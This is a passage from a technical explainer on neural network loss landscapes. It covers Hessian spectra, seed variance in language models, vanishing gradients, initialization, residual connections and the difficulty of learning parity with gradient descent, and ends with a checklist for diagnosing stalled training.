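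Reordering may be unnecessary in very wide networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of two networks, each 16 or 32 times wider than usual, without reordering them. The averaged network lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points for ResNet-20. It behaved like an ensemble of the two originals, but with much smaller outputs. Its loss came close to that of the originals only after Ito and colleagues rescaled those outputs. Without rescaling, the loss rises between the two networks, so they do not share a convex basin of the loss that training minimises.

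### Curvature at the end of training

In small trained networks, Sagun and co-workers found that most eigenvalues of the Hessian form a bulk near zero, with a few large outliers. The number of outliers often equaled the number of classes, according to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020). *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the bulk-and-outlier pattern in full-size VGG and ResNet classifiers.

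The section on saddle points split the Hessian into two sums, one built from the gradients of the outputs and one weighted by the errors. In these classifiers, the outliers come from the first sum and most of the bulk from the second. At zero error only the first sum is left, and it has at most one nonzero eigenvalue for each pair of example and output. A network with a million weights that reaches zero error on 50,000 images with ten classes therefore has at least 500,000 eigenvalues equal to zero.

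In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) offers a more general explanation that also covers transformers. A suitable change to the architecture or the data produces a nearby, highly symmetric case where large groups of eigenvalues are equal or zero. Undoing the change breaks the symmetry and splits these groups into the clusters and outliers that researchers observe.

Some trained networks also had negative Hessian eigenvalues, so they were not at a minimum. Even a spectrum without negative eigenvalues would not show whether a network had reached a good minimum or a spurious one, because the spurious minima that come from duplicated neurons are also flat in some directions.

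The spectrum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is more informative about training speed. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) examined models with tens of millions of weights and found that those with large outlier eigenvalues trained slowly. Batch normalisation moved these outliers back into the bulk of the spectrum. Slow progress in a large network may therefore come from very uneven curvature rather than a local minimum.

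Flat directions also set large networks apart from glasses, the materials behind the spin-glass model. In 2018, Baity-Jesi and co-workers tracked how far the weights moved over different stretches of training. The networks slowed over time, as a glass does, but the cause seemed to be a growing number of flat directions. Once the loss was near zero, the weights kept drifting along the bottom of the landscape. Only networks with too few weights for their data behaved like a typical glass.

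### Language models and the missing floor

Nobody knows the lowest loss a large language model can reach. That loss is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. If a phrase is followed by one token half the time and by each of two others a quarter of the time, a model that predicts exactly these probabilities still has an average loss of 1.04 nats. The best possible loss on all text is an average of such values, and no one can compute it because the true probabilities are unknown.

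An image classifier can get below this kind of limit on its training set by memorising the labels over many passes. A language model trained on each text about once cannot do this because every batch is new, so its loss has a floor above zero. The value of that floor is unknown, and the best loss a network of a given size can reach is higher by another unknown amount. If a run ends at a loss of 2.5, there is therefore no direct way to tell whether it is near a global minimum.

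The spread in loss between random seeds provides indirect evidence about local minima. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a model with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens. When both the initial weights and the data order varied, the final losses had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Varying just one of them gave almost the same spread. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared whole training curves of a model with 124 million weights. On average, the curves differed by 0.011 when only the initial weights changed and by 0.016 when only the data order changed. A loss gap of 0.016 means one model gives the correct token a probability about 1.6 percent higher, as a geometric average.

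Training can still go differently on some seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and found some outlier runs. Models with similar losses can also differ in ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Losses on Wikipedia text were relatively stable across runs, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed.

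The small spread makes it unlikely that ordinary runs end in minima of very different quality, as they did in the small teacher-student networks of Huang and colleagues. All runs could still end equally far above the lowest possible loss, as the spin-glass model predicts.

The same limitation applies to forecasts. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Such accuracy suggests that the outcome does not depend on whether a particular run happens to get stuck. But the formulas extrapolate from the results of training smaller models, so if training regularly fell short of the lowest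 possible loss, the forecast would already include that shortfall.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how benchmark scores changed as the weights moved away from their trained values in random directions. Scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This basin shape was clearer in larger models. It depends partly on the scoring, because an answer counts as right until another becomes more probable. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score may not change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. With benchmarks based on probabilities, the landscape was smooth.

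Better training sometimes shows that an earlier run had not reached the lowest possible loss. For example, a run that Merrill and colleagues trained with growing batches ended at a slightly lower loss than the original OLMo 1B run. The original run was not necessarily in a local minimum, because this kind of training ends when the planned data run out, whether or not the gradient has reached zero.

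## Where training still gets stuck

The runs in the previous section reached similar losses from every seed, but they used starting weights and architectures that researchers had developed because earlier networks failed to train. People often blamed those failures on local minima because the loss stopped falling while it was still high. Most of the failures had other causes, which need different remedies. Whatever the shape of the loss landscape, gradient descent also fails to learn some functions that a moderately sized network can represent.

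### Gradients that shrink from layer to layer

At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the derivative by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. For the logistic function, this slope is o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output, so it is at most 0.25. In a chain of single logistic units with all weights equal to 1, ten layers therefore multiply the derivative by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The outputs in such a chain settle near 0.66, where the slope is 0.225, so the actual factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

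Larger weights can offset small slopes, but they also tend to push the units towards saturation, where the slopes are even smaller. A weight of 4 offsets a slope of 0.25, but at an output of 0.95 the slope is only 0.0475, and the weight would have to be 21. When the gradient shrinks in this way, the early layers hardly learn, and the loss levels off much as it would at a minimum. Hochreiter analysed this problem, which became known as the vanishing gradient problem, in a 1991 thesis.

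In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio trained networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer to recognise shapes in synthetic images, and recorded the outputs of every hidden layer during training. In logistic networks, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon fell to almost 0, where the slope of the logistic function is also almost 0. A network with four hidden layers began to leave this state after about 100 epochs, but one with five never left it during training.

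Their proposed explanation is that the random lower layers at first compute nothing useful for predicting the label, so the output layer does better by relying on its biases. Training therefore suppresses the signal from the last hidden layer by pushing its outputs towards 0. This is harmless for a tanh unit, which is steepest at an output of 0, but a logistic unit saturates there and blocks the gradient that the lower layers need to become useful.

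### The scale of the initial weights

Glorot and Bengio also found a problem with the usual starting weights, drawn uniformly from the range ±1/√n for a layer with n inputs. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n). Since tanh is nearly linear around zero, each layer of n units multiplies the variance of the derivatives by n × 1/(3n) = 1/3 during backpropagation. After five layers, 1/243 of the variance remains. The outputs shrink in the same way on the forward pass.

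The gradient for a weight is the product of a forward output and a backward derivative. Early layers have larger outputs and smaller derivatives, while late layers have smaller outputs and larger derivatives, so the weight gradients in these tanh networks had roughly the same variance in every layer. Adding layers shrinks the gradients throughout the network. Glorot and Bengio proposed giving the initial weights a variance of 2/(n + n′) in a layer with n inputs and n′ outputs. When all layers are equally wide, this makes the factor by which each layer scales the variance equal to 1.

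ReLU networks need larger initial weights because a ReLU removes the negative half of its inputs, which halves their mean square. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore used a variance of 2/n. Under Glorot and Bengio's older rule, the signal in a ReLU network shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, to about 1/2,000 of its original size after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. A 22-layer network converged under both rules, although its error began to fall later under the older one. A 30-layer network converged under the new rule but stalled under the older one.

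The same calculation explains why an earlier method failed. Many people drew all initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the width of the layer. In one image classifier with ten convolutional layers, this made the gradient that reached the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than under the new rule. The classifier's designers had worked around the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to initialize the deeper ones.

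Initial weights that are too small place a deep network near the degenerate saddle at the origin, where the time to escape grows as a power of the inverse of their size. If the weights are too large, the signal grows from layer to layer and training diverges, or the units saturate. The initialization rule from He and colleagues changes only where training starts, not the loss or its minima.

A good initial scale may not last as the weights change, but batch normalisation corrects the scale throughout training. When it follows a layer, multiplying all that layer's weights by 10 or 0.1 has almost no effect on the normalised values, so scale errors no longer multiply from layer to layer.

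### Units that stay off

A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on, which removes the sigmoid's factor of 0.25. But a unit that is off for every example receives no gradient, and practitioners call it dead. It can recover if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), units are often inactive at individual steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

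The trap that Świrszcz and colleagues described, in which a whole layer is off for every example, mainly threatens networks that are narrow and deep. With symmetric random weights and no biases, a unit is off for a given input with probability ½. The signal from that input therefore dies somewhere in L layers of N units with probability

1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) gives an upper limit on the chance that the whole network starts out constant. For a ten-layer network, this limit is 94 percent with two units per layer, 1 percent with ten, and practically zero with a hundred.

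Individual dead units also occur in language models. *Aurora* (2026) counted units whose activity fell below set thresholds. In the model Rnj-1, a large share of the units in the early layers were dead, but fewer than 0.1 percent were dead in each layer after the tenth. Almost all the dead units were dead on code, mathematics and ordinary text alike. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests this is because their SiLU activation generally has a nonzero slope for negative inputs.

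Dead units waste capacity, but they do not show the loss is stuck. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) points out that a network with few live units at the end of training is not necessarily poor.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

Better initialisation and normalisation let networks with tens of layers start to converge, but adding layers could still raise the training error. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one had a higher training error throughout. Copying the 18-layer network's layers and having the extra ones pass their inputs on unchanged would have given the same error as the shallower network, so training missed a better solution. The paper conjectures that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, which would mean that the 34-layer network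 had not reached a minimum.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" used residual connections to make deep networks easier to train. A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), giving x + F(x). The slope of the block is then 1 + F′ instead of F′. If F′ is 0.1 in each of ten blocks, the product of the slopes is 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ without the connections. With residual connections, the 34-layer network had a lower training error than the 18-layer one, and its error on new images was 2.8 percentage points lower.

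*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks, but only from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate ten times lower but trained for the same number of epochs as the others, which may explain part of this difference.

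### Skip connections that remove spurious minima

Residual connections are a type of skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved that a skip connection can remove spurious local minima in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (2026). They used a teacher-student setup with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, normally distributed inputs and the population loss. Their skip connection adds a trainable linear function of the input to the network's output.

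The proof starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z,

which splits every such network into a part made of absolute values and a linear part. With normally distributed inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss is the sum of a mismatch between the absolute-value parts and a mismatch between the linear parts. Without a skip, the hidden weights have to reduce both, and a change that improves one can make the other worse. A trainable skip can cancel the linear mismatch whatever the hidden units do, which leaves only the first term.

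Zimmermann and colleagues showed that every local minimum then has zero loss, provided that

- the teacher's output weights are positive
- the weight vectors of the teacher's hidden units all lie in one plane
- the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher
- the student's output weights at the minimum are not negative.

Without the skip connection, extra width may not help. One constructed teacher network has two inputs and three hidden units, with weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Every student network with three or more hidden units has a spurious minimum when it learns from this teacher. In students with more than three, this minimum comes from splitting one unit into copies, as in Fukumizu and Amari's construction. The theorem does not establish how often training ends at this minimum.

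These results do not explain why residual networks succeed at image recognition, because the theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a trained skip from input to output. Residual networks have many layers, and their skips usually pass a block's input on unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues expect that the condition about the plane is unnecessary but have not proved it. They also have not shown whether gradient descent converges.

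### Parity, which the gradient hardly reveals

The parity of a set of inputs, each 1 or −1, is their product, so it is 1 if an even number of them are −1. XOR is the parity of two inputs. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10n hidden ReLU units to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of n inputs. A network of this size can represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

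The reason lies in how little the gradient depends on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the parity it should learn. For half the squared error, the derivative for a weight w is the average over all inputs of

(p − h) ∂p/∂w.

Only the term −h ∂p/∂w involves the target h, and its average is minus the correlation between h and the function g = ∂p/∂w. The product of two different parities is also a parity and averages to zero, so different parities are uncorrelated. The 2ⁿ parities form a complete set of perpendicular functions, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to the average of g². For a parity picked at random, the squared correlation with g is therefore, on average, 2^(−n) times the average of g².

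Adding this up over all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For n = 30, this bound is about a billionth of G², so the typical deviation, its square root, is at most about G/33,000. For n = 100, the typical deviation is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ G, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

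Because the calculation averages over all possible inputs, it contains no sampling noise. Full-batch training on every input would follow exactly this gradient, so larger batches cannot solve the problem. On a training set of m random examples, the gradient also has sampling error of order G/√m, which hides the signal unless m is around 2ⁿ. The bound holds for every architecture and at every setting of the weights, whether or not there are spurious minima. Training takes almost the same path whichever parity produced the labels, so it is very unlikely to reach the right one.

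### What the hardness result leaves open

The examples identify the parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each noiseless example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and that solving these equations reveals the subset in polynomial time. Gradient descent uses averages, in which this information almost disappears.

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that the limitation depends on numerical precision. If the rounding error is large enough relative to the number of examples m, full-batch gradient descent is no more powerful than a statistical query algorithm, which receives only approximate averages over the data and cannot learn parities efficiently. If the rounding error is below 1/(8m), full-batch training can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples. For 60,000 examples, 19 bits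 of precision would be enough. The proof uses networks specially built to carry out another algorithm through their gradients, so it does not suggest that ordinary networks would learn parity at higher precision.

The difficulty also depends on not knowing the subset. The parity of all n inputs is a single known function, and Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that the starting weights then determine whether a network learns it. If every hidden weight starts at 1 or −1, a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns this parity in polynomially many steps. The total input of a hidden unit is then n − 2j, where j is the number of inputs whose sign differs from that of their weight. Whether j is even or odd gives the parity, apart from a fixed sign, so the output layer can compute the parity from the hidden units. Normally distributed starting weights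 don't produce this pattern. For these weights, and a loss equal to minus the product of output and target, Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a little added noise does no better than guessing in polynomially many steps.

### A landscape without bad minima that is still hard

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a model can have no spurious minima and still be unable to learn parity. They studied tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks. Each node combines its inputs through a function that is linear in each input separately, such as xy, and passes the result towards the root. These networks can compute any Boolean formula in which each variable appears once, including every parity.

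Their theorem concerns minimum-norm points, where the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible without changing the network's function. In the two-weight network of the first section, these are the points with u² = v². For every target that the tree can represent exactly, each minimum-norm local minimum is global, with zero loss. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays on such points. From any other point with nonzero loss, there is a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Yet the class contains all the parities, so gradient descent, modelled as a statistical query algorithm, cannot learn every target in it in polynomially many steps.

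Furman and colleagues suggest that degenerate saddles cause the delay. For the parity of all n inputs, they examined the point where every entry of every node equals ½ and the output is the same for all inputs. This point is a saddle of order at least n/2, so the loss at a small distance r from it can be lower by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 32 inputs and r = 0.1, this limit is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant.

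This link between the saddle and the hardness is plausible but unproven. The hardness theorem concerns parity over an unknown subset of the inputs, while the saddle occurs for parity over all inputs, where the subset is known. Furman and colleagues do not show that training from a random start comes near this saddle.

### Parities that networks do learn

A parity of a small number k of the n inputs is much easier to learn. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 inputs out of 30, so the average share of the gradient that identifies the target is 1/4,060 instead of one billionth. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 out of 10, 20 or 30 inputs, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination of settings, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs solved the task within 100,000 steps.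 The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k.

Training did not appear to be a random search, although the loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, as it would in one. A random search would have succeeded unusually early in some of the million runs, but none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and little on the batches.

A single ReLU unit with five inputs shows what happens during the plateau. Its weights all equal 1, the target is x₁x₂, and the loss is minus the product of output and target. The derivative for weight i is minus the average of x₁x₂xᵢ over all input vectors, with the term set to zero when the unit is off. For i = 1, x₁² equals 1 and only x₂ is left, which correlates fairly strongly with the unit being on. For i = 3, the product x₁x₂x₃ remains, which correlates more weakly. The derivatives are −3/16 for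 the two relevant weights and +1/16 for the other three. Each step therefore starts to separate the relevant inputs from the rest, although a single unit cannot represent the target.

Barak and colleagues proved convergence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and special starting weights, but only with very large batches. The theorem doesn't cover their successful runs with small batches. For an idealised network, they proved that the error rate under gradient flow stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of the time before convergence. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rises steadily while the loss is flat.

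Extra labels can help where the gradient is weak. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to tell whether the number of downward-sloping lines in k images was even or odd. Training on the final answer alone made no visible progress once k was large enough. When they also trained the image-processing part on the slope of each line, the network learned the same task in far fewer steps.

### Finding out why a run is stuck

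The first step is to establish whether a lower training loss is possible. One test is to replace the labels with the outputs of another network of the same architecture, which makes zero loss achievable. However, changing the targets also changes the loss landscape. If a lower loss is possible, the following checks narrow down the cause.

| Check | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient norm, layer by layer | Clearly above zero while the loss stalls | Oscillation from too high a learning rate |
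| | Tiny from the first step | Bad initial scale or saturated units |
| | Exactly zero for a unit's incoming weights on every example | Inactive unit |
| Lowest Hessian eigenvalue, once the gradient is small | Clearly negative | A saddle or a slope, and no minimum |
| | Close to zero | A flat minimum, a degenerate saddle or a plateau |
| Several seeds | Separate levels of final loss | Spurious minima |
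| | All runs no better than guessing | Bad scale, or a gradient with little information about the target |
| Wider network | Much lower loss | Too little capacity, or minima that extra width removes |
| | No improvement | Scale, learning rate or the target itself |
| Lower learning rate | The loss drops and keeps falling | The old rate limited progress |
| | The loss drops and levels off again | A minimum or a plateau |

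The gradient has to be computed on the full training set or a very large sample. Standard methods find the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, without writing the matrix out. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradients. In ReLU networks, the Hessian does not capture the bends where units switch on or off, so it is worth trying small random moves as well.

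Raising the learning rate is a weaker test than lowering it. If doubling the rate halves the length of a plateau, training was probably moving down a gentle slope. But a sudden escape at a high rate proves little, as with the stuck XOR network of 1985.

If training does no better than guessing with every seed and network width tried, testing a smaller version of the task is more informative than testing a bigger network. With a parity-like target, training succeeds when there are only a few inputs, but the number of steps needed grows steeply with each input added. In that case, the next remedy to try is training with labels for intermediate results.
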